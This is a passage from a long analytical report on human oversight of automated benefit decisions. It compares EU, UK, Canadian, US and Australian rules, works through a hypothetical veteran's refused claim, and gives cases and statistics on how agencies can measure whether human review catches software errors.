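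Binns and Veale found it unclear where in a process the decision takes place, and warned that attention to the last step can distract from important earlier ones. The SCHUFA judgment partly resolves this, because the court accepted that an earlier step can count as the decision if it largely determines the result. The court did not say what happens when an earlier step only narrows the choice, or when a score matters greatly for one group of claimants and hardly at all for another. Binns and Veale also doubted that courts could find clear, fair and consistent answers for many realistic systems, and one judgment about credit scores has not removed that doubt.

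### Has the EU changed Article 22?

The European Commission proposed changing the article in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The proposal would have replaced the right with a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission was abandoning the general ban.

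The national governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, were also unconvinced. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital-rights network EDRi welcomed a compromise text that appeared to drop the change to the article's structure. A later draft in May, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again described a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, but kept a clarification that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. That clarification could matter a good deal to banks and insurers, but little to an agency that decides claims under a statute.

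The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that negotiations on a final text cannot begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own position. The original Article 22, as interpreted by the court, therefore still applies in December 2026.

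### Four other approaches

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, and its Article 14 covers human oversight. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments. In the United States, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025 on how federal agencies use AI.

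| Rules | Who is covered | What the person must be able to do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Anyone facing a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Examine the case and change the result; otherwise the decision may count as automated | Human intervention, a chance to respond, and a way to contest the decision |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People whom high-risk AI affects, including applicants for public benefits | Understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it | An explanation of the system's role, and a complaint to a regulator |
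| UK Act | Anyone facing a significant decision with no meaningful human involvement | Take a meaningful part in the decision | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention, and a way to contest the decision |
| Canadian directive | Clients of federal departments, if software makes or assists a decision about them | Make the final decision at the two higher impact levels | An explanation, and information about existing ways to challenge the decision |
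| M-25-21 | People affected by a federal agency's high-impact AI | Oversee the system and intervene, with suitable training | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate |

### The AI Act regulates the system

Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively, regardless of who made a particular decision. They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and interrupt the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. A separate article obliges the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

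The act's high-risk list includes AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, even if an official makes the final decision. The act makes exceptions for narrow procedural tasks and preparatory work. Software that only sorts documents to prepare a case may therefore qualify for an exception, unless it profiles people by evaluating personal matters such as their health or finances.

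The act also excludes simple software that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably would not cover a program as simple as VA's death-benefit rules. It is not always obvious which software is excluded, because some systems that reason from coded knowledge do count as AI. Article 22 of the GDPR has no exclusion for simple software.

None of the high-risk requirements applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the group that includes benefits software. It did so because neither the technical standards nor the national bodies that would check compliance were ready. By October, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the standards organisations had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

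Public agencies have even longer to comply for older systems, until 2 August 2030. This would cover a benefits model that an agency starts to use in November 2027, provided its design does not change significantly. The regulation also weakened a duty that already applied. Organisations used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they have to take measures to support that knowledge. An agency can therefore arrange a course without having to show that its reviewing officials learned enough from it.

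### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK addresses the nominal signature in the definition itself, which depends on whether a person's involvement was meaningful. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The act does not specify how long a review should take or what the reviewer must read, but ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

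British courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment but are not bound by it, because the CJEU decided the case after Brexit. The CJEU asked how strongly the lender relied on the score, whereas the UK definition depends on what the person contributed. The two tests could therefore produce different results for a bank whose staff read each application thoroughly but follow nearly every low score.

Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK. Since the reform took effect in February 2026, organisations have been able to use software alone to make most decisions that significantly affect people, provided they tell those affected about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter conditions remain for health data and other sensitive information. An agency that checks people's income therefore has more freedom to automate than one that assesses their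 disabilities.

### Canada and the United States cover assistance too

Canada's directive applies whether technology assists an official's judgment or replaces it, so a department cannot avoid the rules by having an official sign the decision. Before using a system, the department completes a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels, ranging from little or no effect on people to very serious and irreversible effects. Software may decide alone at the two lower levels, but at the two higher levels people must be involved during the process and a person must make the final decision. A June 2025 revision kept this basic structure.

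The classification is the weak point because a department assesses its own system, and that assessment determines how much human involvement the department must provide. A department might consider a temporary loss of benefits moderate and reversible, when it could be much worse for a tenant who cannot pay the rent in the meantime.

M-25-21 applies if an AI system's output is "a principal basis" for a decision with legal or other significant effects, such as access to government benefits. This test resembles SCHUFA's "draws strongly". Under the memorandum, AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt minimum practices, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring and operator training. They are supposed to stop using a system that does not comply, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement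 in some circumstances.

Like the AI Act, the memorandum excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't cover VA's automatic grants of death benefits. The PACT Act's principle against end-to-end automation has no such exclusion, but VA's lawyers consider the principle non-binding.

The Canadian directive and the American memorandum are instructions from a government to its own departments. They can cover more systems than Article 22 does, but a claimant generally cannot sue an agency solely for breaching them.

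### One refusal, approved in two minutes

Suppose Holt's claim reaches an agency in each of these places. A statistical model, trained on past claims, recommends a refusal because it found no record of his fall. The army's accident report is on page 41 of a 60-page file, but that page is a scan that the software could not read. An official reads the one-page draft and approves it after two minutes, which is too little time to read the whole file. According to the agency's logs, its officials approve 98 percent of recommended refusals.

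In the EU, Holt would rely on SCHUFA and argue that the model had decided his claim before the official saw it. The 98 percent figure is his best evidence. The two-minute review also helps him because it suggests that the official's involvement was token, although a short review can be adequate when the answer is obvious from a single page. The agency would argue that SCHUFA concerned a separate company and that its officials are free to disagree with the model. If Holt wins that argument, the agency must show that a law authorised the automated refusal, protected his rights and permitted the use of his health data. Without such a law, the agency has broken the GDPR, and telling Holt that he may ask for a human review does not remedy the breach. If he loses, Article 22 does not protect him, even though the official missed the report.

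The AI Act would not help Holt in December 2026 because the relevant requirements would not yet apply. Once they do, he could ask for a clear explanation of the model's role in the decision. A regulator could examine whether the software warned officials about unreadable pages and let them override a recommendation, and whether the agency had chosen a competent reviewer. A hurried approval would not by itself show that the design was defective, since Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system but does not set a minimum effort for each file. A breach of the Act would also not automatically cancel the refusal.

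A UK court or regulator would focus on whether the official was meaningfully involved. Holt has a strong case that she was not. She read only the model's account of the claim, so she had no independent basis for disagreeing with it, and the recommendation came almost entirely from profiling. If Holt succeeded, he could insist that someone with access to the whole file review the decision. Because the decision used health data, the agency would also have to meet the stricter conditions for automating it. The agency might avoid both requirements if it could show that the official had checked the accident records before approving the refusal.

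A Canadian department could not deny that the directive applied, because the software at least assisted the decision. Its obligations would depend on the system's impact level. If the department had placed the system at the second level, software could have refused the claim with no official involved, and the two-minute approval would be more than the directive required. At the third level, a person must make the final decision. The department would cite the signature as evidence that a person had done so, and Holt would reply that approving an unread file is not making a decision. The directive would entitle him to expect an explanation and information about how to challenge the refusal, but to overturn it he would have to use the ordinary appeal or ask a court to review whether the refusal was reasonable.

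Under M-25-21, the model would count as high-impact even though an official approved the refusal, because its output was a principal basis for denying a federal benefit. The agency should have tested the model on scanned pages before using it, trained the official to look for what a draft leaves out, and offered Holt a timely human review. If it did none of this, the agency's leadership and the White House could order it to stop using the model. Holt could not enforce the memorandum, so he would have to file an ordinary appeal and direct the next official to page 41.

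## Who answers for a wrong decision, and how can it be contested?

Frank Holt's claim failed because software could not read page 41 and an official approved the refusal after reading only the draft. If Holt complains, the agency will find only the official's name on the decision. But several other people could have prevented the mistake, most of them long before Holt applied.

### The people behind one mistake

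| Who | What they could have known | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| The staff who wrote the rules for unreadable pages | Old army files contain poor scans | They could have made the software stop the case |
| The contractor that built the model | How often it failed on scans in tests | It could have fixed the fault or warned the agency |
| The manager who set the workload | How many minutes officials spent on each file | The daily target |
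| The official who approved the refusal | The file had 60 pages, and the draft cited no accident report | She could have looked for the report |
| The quality reviewer | Other drafts had missed scanned pages too | A report of the fault could have led the agency to reopen similar cases |
| The legislature | How the agency planned to decide claims, and with how many staff | It could have required tests, or paid for more officials |

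Nobody on this list knew everything. The contractor might have known that its model misreads 3 percent of pages, but not that a misread page would decide Holt's claim. The official, who could have found that page, probably didn't know how often the model misread pages.

Her manager's target matters because it limits the time officials can spend on each file. If they must finish 30 files in an eight-hour day, they have 16 minutes for each. A 60-page file like Holt's takes an hour to read at a minute a page, so an official who read every page of such files would finish eight a day.

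Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that holding a person responsible can be legitimate if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. By that standard, the official in Holt's case is not mainly to blame. She would be if she had been given an hour and a warning that page 41 was unreadable, and had signed anyway.

Thomas told Congress that it is sometimes hard to tell who is accountable for a decision made with generative AI, which could complicate appeals for veterans and VA staff.

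### Why the nearest person takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term for a person who has limited control over an automated system but protects it by taking the blame when it fails.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and misleading readings led the operators to think there was too much water, so they shut off the backup pumps. Less than two weeks later, a newspaper blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made the accident worse, but the plant's managers had ignored persistent trouble with clogged filters and had told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves.

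*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes a similar argument after Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man solely because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the companies behind the technology also blamed the people using it. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The investigators should have checked the match, but the chief had decided to give them such an unreliable tool.

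Elish studied accidents that made the news, but when a benefits office wrongly refuses a knee claim, the mistake seldom gets reported. The official may never hear about it, and Holt bears the consequences.

### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all three approaches give people a task they usually cannot perform. People defer to software too readily, and they often make the result worse when they overrule it. For example, judges in several US jurisdictions regularly overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which inflated detention rates.

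The task is also contradictory, since agencies often adopt software because it predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to catch its errors. Green finds a similar problem in *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score, but there is no reason to use a score if it may never change a sentence.

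Green's other main objection is that oversight policies legitimise flawed software. An agency can promote its algorithm as more objective than people, then answer critics by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. Austria's employment service praised the precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers receive, but also called it a mere "second opinion". Such policies let leaders and vendors take credit for good results and blame frontline staff for bad ones.

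People can sometimes oversee software effectively. Staff in Allegheny County often investigated families whose risk scores were wrongly low, and Green acknowledges the study of their decisions as an exception to the claim that people cannot oversee software. But an agency can't assume that its own officials will do as well. Green also notes that even if reviewers were reliable, relying on them would make leaders less accountable for the systems they chose.

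Green would still let officials oversee software, but an agency would first have to justify the software in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would have to review and approve that justification before the agency could use the software. In Holt's case, someone would have had to test whether officials notice missing pages. Advance approval is less useful against later changes, such as the new law that led VA's burial software to refuse valid claims.

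### What is the official there to do?

One reply to Green is that a named official preserves discretion and gives the claimant someone to persuade. Australia's aged care system removed that discretion for most of a year. An automated tool decided older people's support packages, and staff could not override it even when they believed it was wrong, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. Some people lost support while their health was getting worse.

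Crootof and colleagues agree with Green that lawmakers often add a person to an automated system carelessly. They argue that lawmakers should specify the person's role and then regulate the whole system so that the person can perform it. That role might be to correct errors, explain decisions, show respect for the people affected, slow the process down or accept legal responsibility. Some people are included mainly to protect their own jobs, or to show that the agency has done something.

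These roles require different powers. An official who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while one who only explains it needs to understand the software but not overrule it. Holt's agency should have given its official a list of unreadable pages if it wanted her to find missing evidence. If it wanted her only to explain the refusal to Holt, it should not have told the public she was checking for mistakes.

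US railway rules, one possible model, require designers of automatic train control to allow for the operator's imperfect memory, give timely feedback on what the system has done and why, and record their assumptions about human performance for comparison with later experience. A benefits agency could likewise record its assumption that officials will find nine in ten missing documents, then check whether they do. Crootof and colleagues caution that such expensive regulation may be harder to justify where mistakes do not injure or kill people. But losing home care can put a person in physical danger.

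Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud without any official taking part. It sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not monitor, then began taking tax refunds and wages from those who failed to reply. A later audit found that 93 percent of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44 percent when a person had reviewed the case. Reviewers may have received different cases, so the gap does not measure how many errors they caught. After a class action, the state promised to involve a person in every fraud decision, but it also needed better software, because nearly half of the accusations that reviewers approved were wrong.

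Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, develop Green's argument into a criticism of the phrase "human in the loop". They compare its use to greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates its environmental record. The phrase suits control systems, such as a remotely operated robot, where a person receives information from sensors and sends back instructions. A benefit decision has no such loop, and the phrase leaves unclear what the official sees or can change.

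*Humanwashing* cites a review of more than a hundred studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, with the losses in decision tasks. Officials may still decide better with software than without it, because a team can do worse than its better member and still beat the other one. The essay adds no new experiment, but it usefully suggests asking any agency that promises human oversight what effect the person has and what evidence shows it.

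### What Holt needs to know before he appeals

Due process under the US Constitution generally requires the government to give people notice and a chance to be heard before it takes away something important. In *Technological Due Process*, Citron (2008) argued that automation had weakened both protections. Notices were too vague to answer, and some benefits systems, including those in Colorado and Texas, kept no audit trail recording the facts and rules behind each step. Officials hearing appeals tended to presume that the computer was right. Programmers had also changed the substance of rules while turning them into code, so agencies were applying policies that nobody had debated. Citron called for a "technological due process" to restore the protections.

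For a decision that passes through several stages, this means telling the claimant the result, whether software took part, and at which stage. Otherwise Holt will assume that the official read the accident report and didn't believe it, and he will waste his appeal defending the report's credibility.

Holt also needs a list of the evidence that the software and the official relied on, and of any pages the software couldn't read. VA's automated letters, which usually listed only a death certificate, would not have been enough. The reasons should connect the evidence to the rule. Holt would know what to send if the letter said "we found no record of a fall" rather than just "your condition is not related to service."

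Finally, someone contesting a decision needs a record of what the official changed in the software's draft. If the final decision is identical to the draft, and the log shows that the official opened no other document, they can argue that nobody has yet considered their evidence. If the official rewrote the reasons after reading the file, they should respond to the official's reasons, not the software's. Officials may reasonably worry that managers will use these logs to monitor them, so the agency should limit that use.

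Claimants often get little information about how agencies reach their decisions. The National Health Law Program's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State* describes a lawsuit seeking clear notice of how Nebraska decides disability funding. *Automation and the Fight for Healthcare* (Osman, Paul and Weil, 2025) describes requests to all 50 states for records on home-care algorithms. Fewer than half supplied documents, and four refused because of the commercial interests of the companies that had built the algorithms.

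Even with the records, a claimant may need an expert to find the fault. Under the 1976 case *Mathews v. Eldridge*, US courts decide how much procedure a person is due partly by weighing its cost against its likely benefit. Citron argued that this test works badly for software because examining a program has a high fixed cost, while the benefits are spread over many cases. Suppose an expert charges $30,000 and Holt's claim is worth $6,000. The expense looks unreasonable for Holt alone, but if the same fault affected 500 similar claims, finding it would be worth $3 million. Citron therefore wanted agencies to investigate their own systems more actively instead of leaving each claimant to prove the fault.

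Language models have also drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies, as Boughey (2026) notes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*.

### Winning a case without fixing the software

An appeal can correct Holt's decision without fixing the software, which would still be unable to read the next claimant's page 41. As Osman and colleagues point out, the algorithm does not change when one person wins. Lawyers who could challenge the system are busy with individual appeals, and many free legal services are not allowed to bring class actions.

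In Arkansas, it took several lawsuits to move from contesting individual cases to contesting the system itself. ARChoices, a Medicaid programme, pays aides to help disabled people at home. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person received, but on 1 January 2016 the state switched to an algorithm called RUGs. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016), 47 percent of participants lost hours. One of them was Ethel Jacobs, who was 90, had advanced dementia and used a feeding tube. Her hours fell from 46 a week to 35.

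A federal judge ruled that year that the state had not properly notified people of the change. Better notices would not have changed the algorithm, so seven participants sued in state court in January 2017. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Seven Individuals with Disabilities Continue the Legal Fight* (2017), their lawyer said the agency's leaders did not understand the system "well enough to explain how it works".

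In February the court stopped the agency from using the algorithm to cut those seven people's hours. The order, quoted in the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, did not protect anyone else. In May 2018 the court barred the algorithm itself because the state had not given adequate public notice before adopting it.

Arkansas then asked the federal government whether the state could award hours without the algorithm. A federal official answered that the state could not let nurses use discretion, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. Arkansas had chosen the algorithm, but it could now cite the federal answer as a reason not to return to the nurses' judgment.

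In 2019 the state introduced a replacement. According to *Elder v. Putnam*, a federal court case about the new system, a nurse from the contractor Optum asks a set of questions, and an algorithm uses the answers to determine eligibility. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the claimants' side, reports that the system found 30 percent of participants ineligible for any care, and that many lost their care before they could appeal. In 2023 three of them settled with the state for $460,000, including legal costs, and the state agreed to improve the programme for all of its roughly 11,000 participants (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Three Disabled Arkansans Obtain Historic Settlement and Program Improvements*, 2023).

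Missouri avoided much of the trouble Arkansas had by publishing a draft of its home-care algorithm in 2018, before using it. Lawyers, care providers and technical experts audited the draft and estimated that more than half of recipients would lose their care. The final version removed far fewer, although some long-time recipients still lost their care. Arkansas had used its algorithm for more than two years before a court barred it.

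Osman and colleagues argue instead that debates about accuracy distract from the political question of who has a right to care, and they want universal home care rather than fairer algorithms. Minutes they obtained from Nebraska support part of this argument. Consultants there offered to adjust an algorithm so that fewer current participants would qualify, if the state wished. A legislature should make a choice like that openly. But the technical audit in Missouri kept many people in the programme, so it would be a mistake to give up such audits while the political argument continues.

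### Robodebt and the unfinished reforms in Australia

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, officials no longer checked decisions that people owed money. Software compared the income that welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual tax records, spreading the annual income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$13,000 in six months of work, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other six. The software would assign them A$500 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 when they earned nothing, so they would appear to have hidden income. Staff had previously investigated such discrepancies, but under Robodebt recipients had to prove that they did not owe the debt, often with payslips from years before.

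The scheme wrongly assessed at least 450,000 people as owing money, according to independent member of parliament Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026). The government later repaid money and settled class actions. In July 2023, a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, found that the scheme had been unlawful and that some officials had tried to mislead the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The government responded with a bill to require public servants to assist the Ombudsman's investigations, according to iTnews' *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill*.

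Repayment helped the people Robodebt had pursued. To prevent another such scheme, the commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor them. The government accepted both recommendations but had carried out neither by September 2026. It consulted the public in 2024 and early 2025, and in July 2026 gave the Attorney-General the task of developing a framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

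Chaney introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. It would require agencies to assess risks and explain automated decisions, and would generally stop them from automating discretionary judgments, according to a summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). It would also create a right to a fast review. The government is preparing its own rules, so it is unlikely to support the bill.

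Agencies have continued to automate in the meantime. The government has agreed to let staff override the aged-care tool, but only when a result is "clearly incorrect", so a merely doubtful result still stands. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported in October that severe automated penalties for welfare recipients would resume the following week. The government had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of software errors and failures to apply the law correctly. The department promised IT changes and better training, but advocates said it had not shown that the problems were solved.

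*Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reported that Parliament also passed a disability insurance bill in August amid disputes about automation. A June commentary from UTS (2026), a university in Sydney, had warned that the bill would let software decide what support a disabled person needs and leave the details to later guidance.

A right of appeal may achieve little if reviewers cannot change an automated decision themselves. In an opinion piece on Australia's new automated programmes, The New Daily (2026) described reviews in which the reviewer, or even the tribunal, can only order another assessment, after which the system decides again. A new assessment can help someone whose first assessor wrote down the wrong answer, but it will produce the same result if the answers were right and the algorithm is at fault.

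## How can an agency tell whether its human review works?

Few people appeal, and a successful appeal may leave the software unchanged, so agencies depend mostly on their own quality reviewers to find mistakes. These checks can fail badly, as they did in VA's project to automate blood pressure claims.

The project's software compiled evidence sheets, many of which left out or misdated readings. VA had members of a local quality team check the sheets for 167 of the 183 claims that the project completed by September 2022. According to VA OIG, VA reported 100 percent accuracy for sheets that the inspector general's team had found deficient. Problems with the sheets were recorded in project documents as early as January 2022, but the project's leaders did not question the perfect score.

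When the inspector general showed the leaders a list of defects that November, they could not explain why their reviewers had missed them. One leader said local quality staff may have been wrong for the job because they were not experts in automation. VA replaced the local staff with a contractor, which found defects in every sheet it examined.

The local team's sample was large enough. The inspector general had found unreliable information in 28 of 60 sheets, and at that rate about 78 of the local team's 167 sheets would have been defective. Checking more sheets does not help if the reviewers cannot recognise a defect. For example, someone who reads only the sheet cannot tell that a reading was omitted.

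By contrast, hardly anyone checked the officials' decisions. VA's ordinary quality reviews sampled only three of the 183 and found no errors. Even if 27 percent of all the decisions were wrong, a review of three would have about a 39 percent chance (0.73³) of finding no errors. With ten decisions, that chance falls to about 4 percent, but it is about 23 percent if reviewers recognise only half of the errors they see.

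VA's head of quality sampling told the inspector general that the ordinary reviews were not designed to measure accuracy for a single disability, so a small project could make many mistakes without affecting any figure that managers saw. In February 2023, VA still had no plans for further checks of the project's decisions.

### The checklist for automatic grants

VA's service for survivors' benefits had a checklist for reviewing its automatic grants of death benefits. Reviewers used it to check whether the software had extracted the data correctly, followed its programmed requirements and granted the right claims. According to the VA Office of Inspector General, the checklist did not cover favourable findings, form numbers or dates of receipt. The checklist for staff decisions was broader and included whether the summary of evidence was complete. A reviewer could therefore complete the checklist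 for an automatic grant, find nothing wrong, and approve a letter that did not meet the legal requirements for notice.

The service also reviewed the software after each upgrade and whenever staff noticed a trend. In the year the inspector general studied, neither kind of review led to a recommendation to improve the automation.

VA agreed to revise the checklist but said it would never mirror the one for staff. It argued that the staff checklist exists to find "human variance that does not exist" in software that follows fixed requirements. The argument is partly right. An official may remember to list the evidence in one letter and forget in the next, so reviewers have to keep sampling that official's work. Fixed rules treat the same input the same way every time, so reading more letters with the same missing paragraph adds little.

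But this is a reason to compare the letter with the law once, very carefully, and again after each change. VA's checklist mainly compared the software with its own requirements, so if those requirements leave out a legal duty, the software still passes every time. The documents also vary under the same rules, which is how a death certificate that mentioned pulmonary hypertension led to a wrong grant.

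VA's argument will be weaker for newer tools. Thomas noted that VA expects generative AI to be capable of "preliminary adjudication", and warned that the opacity of such systems could make errors harder for VA to detect. A generative model may treat two similar files differently, so reviewers would have to check its work for inconsistency too.

The VA Office of Inspector General replied that it wanted equal scrutiny, not identical checklists. VA set a deadline of 30 April 2026 for finishing the revision, and the inspector general accepted the revision as complete on 8 July. The public record of that decision does not list the new questions.

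### Two offices with the same override rate

To measure its reviewing officials, and not just the finished decisions, an agency might start with how often they override the software. However, good and bad review can produce the same override rate, and two formulas show how much the results can differ.

Let e be the share of the software's recommendations that are wrong, c the share of those mistakes that officials catch, and f the share of correct recommendations that officials wrongly override. If officials reach the right result whenever they catch a mistake, then

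overrides = ec + (1 − e)f

final errors = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Suppose two offices each receive 10,000 recommendations, and the software is wrong in 10 percent of them.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate (c) | 50% | 20% |
| Wrongful override rate (f) | 2% | 5.3% |
| Software mistakes that officials correct | 500 | 200 |
| Correct recommendations that officials override | 180 | about 480 |
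| Override rate | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Software mistakes that officials miss | 500 | 800 |
| Final error rate | 6.8% | 12.8% |

In Office A, human review reduces the error rate from 10 to 6.8 percent. In Office B, it increases the rate to 12.8 percent, so the agency would make fewer mistakes if officials accepted every automated result.

Review reduces errors only when officials correct more recommendations than they spoil (ec > (1 − e)f). This becomes harder as the software improves, because there are fewer mistakes to catch and more correct recommendations to spoil. If the software's error rate fell below about 3.8 percent, even the officials in Office A would introduce more errors than they corrected unless they also became more careful. An agency that upgrades its software should therefore measure its officials' accuracy again.

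To distinguish the offices, the agency can have someone decide a sample of the overridden cases again from scratch. About 74 percent of the overrides in Office A were right, compared with 29 percent in Office B, and a sample of 50 from each would usually reveal a gap that large. The agency also has to sample the recommendations that officials accepted, because those include the mistakes they missed. Accepted recommendations were wrong 5.4 percent of the time in Office A and 8.6 percent in Office B, and distinguishing those rates reliably would take roughly 1,000 cases from each office.

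### Better measures, and what each misses

| Measure | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Blind second decisions | How often an official who has not seen the first result reaches a different one | Mistakes that both officials make, and evidence missing from the file |
| Known errors placed in the queue | The share of mistakes that officials catch | Kinds of mistake that nobody thought to plant |
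| Time per case | Reviews too short for anyone to have read the file | Whether an official who took longer noticed anything |
| Appeal reversals | Wrong refusals that someone contested | Wrong grants, and refusals that people accepted |
| Random checks of automatic grants | Mistakes in cases that no official saw | Rare mistakes, and any defect the reviewer does not look for |

VA already has a specialist review three to five random claims from each rating official every month, and a colleague audits some of the specialist's reviews, according to The War Horse. At four claims a month, each official has 48 claims reviewed a year. For an official who gets 84 percent of claims right, a score based on 48 claims would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so VA should not use these reviews to rank officials with similar scores.

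A reviewer who starts from the finished decision may also be inclined to accept it, much as people in experiments accept wrong advice from software. An agency can avoid this by having a second official decide the case without seeing the first decision, but if the two disagree, it still doesn't know who is wrong. If two officials each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree in 18 percent of cases. Someone has to determine the right answer in those cases before the agency can calculate an error rate.

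The second official should also be independent of the first. In 1989 GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* found that the same staff at VA's regional offices decided claims and reviewed them for errors. VA now has specialists do the reviews, but Derek Debus, a lawyer for veterans, told The War Horse that the arrangement was still "like the police officers investigating themselves".

Planting known errors is the most direct way to measure the catch rate. The agency could take a finished case like Frank Holt's, give it a recommendation one grade too low, place it in an official's queue, and remove it before a letter goes out. If officials catch 25 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 50 percent, with a range of about 36 to 64 percent. If they also corrected 500 real mistakes that month, the software probably made about 1,000.

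That estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. An absurd date, for example, is easy to notice and would make the officials seem better at catching errors than they are. The agency should also plant correct recommendations, because an official who rejects everything would catch every error. Officials should know that the agency runs these tests, but not which cases are tests.

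Time logs are cheaper and work best as a warning. If an official approves a 60-page file in two minutes, the official has not read it. A long review proves much less, because the official may have left the file open while doing something else. Logs also become less reliable once managers use them to judge staff. At VA, claims staff must spend 80 percent of their working hours in a year actively working cases or face a performance plan, according to NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* (2026). Some staff said they got no allowance for training or computer failures, which gives them a reason to make that time look like casework.

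Debus would rather judge VA by how many appeals succeed or go back to staff. An advantage of appeals is that the people who decide them do not work for the office that made the decision. But the figures are easy to misread. NOTUS reported that the number of pending higher-level reviews had doubled since January 2025, while Margarita Devlin, the senior VA benefits official, told Congress that the share of decisions people appeal had stayed at around 11 percent. These can both be true, because VA was deciding more claims, and the number of pending reviews also grows when VA is slow to finish them.

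NOTUS reported that of the more than 10,000 appeals the veterans' court received in fiscal year 2025, 9,600 revealed errors. That figure cannot be applied to all VA decisions, because these veterans had already lost before VA's appeals board and thought their case was worth taking further. A reversal can also leave other mistakes undetected. A lawyer at the appeals board told NOTUS that colleagues under pressure send a case back after finding the first error and leave any others for someone else to find.

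Random checks matter most for automatic grants, because nobody is likely to appeal them. The sample has to be fairly large to give a precise estimate. The inspector general's sample of 160 death-benefit grants, for example, produced an estimate of 124 to 713 wrong payments. To measure a 5 percent error rate to within one percentage point, an agency would need to check around 1,800 grants. A smaller sample can still be useful for finding a faulty rule, since one wrong grant may be enough to reveal it.

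### How accurate are VA's decisions?

VA publishes an issue-based accuracy rate, for single medical conditions, and a claim-based rate, for whole claims. The issue-based rate changed little in 2026. In April, MeriTalk reported a twelve-month rate of 94.02 percent, the highest in two years, and in June the American Legion (2026) reported that it was above 94 percent. VA's target is 98 percent, and according to The War Horse, VA has missed it for more than a decade.

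The claim-based rate varied more. In a March letter to VA, Steve Cohen (2026), a member of Congress from Tennessee, noted that it "appears to be trending down" and stood at 81.73 percent for the three months to the end of February. It was 84 percent by May, and in August NOTUS reported that it was about 83 percent, up from a low of around 79 percent in 2024. A two-point change from one quarter to the next may mean little.

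VA used to be more accurate. An earlier edition of the Veterans Benefits Administration's *Detailed Claims Data*, from when the backlog was about 207,000 claims, showed twelve-month accuracy rates of about 96 percent by issue and 91 percent by claim. Since then, the rate by issue has fallen two points and the rate by claim about eight.

Longer claims might explain some of that difference. If errors on different conditions are independent, the 2026 figures fit an average of three conditions per claim, and the earlier figures fit an average of 2.3 (0.96^2.3 ≈ 0.91). Had the average stayed at 2.3, an issue-based rate of 94 percent would give a claim-based rate of about 87 percent instead of 83. The independence assumption is crude, because one misunderstanding can cause errors on several conditions, but the calculation shows why the claim-based rate can fall faster than the issue-based rate.

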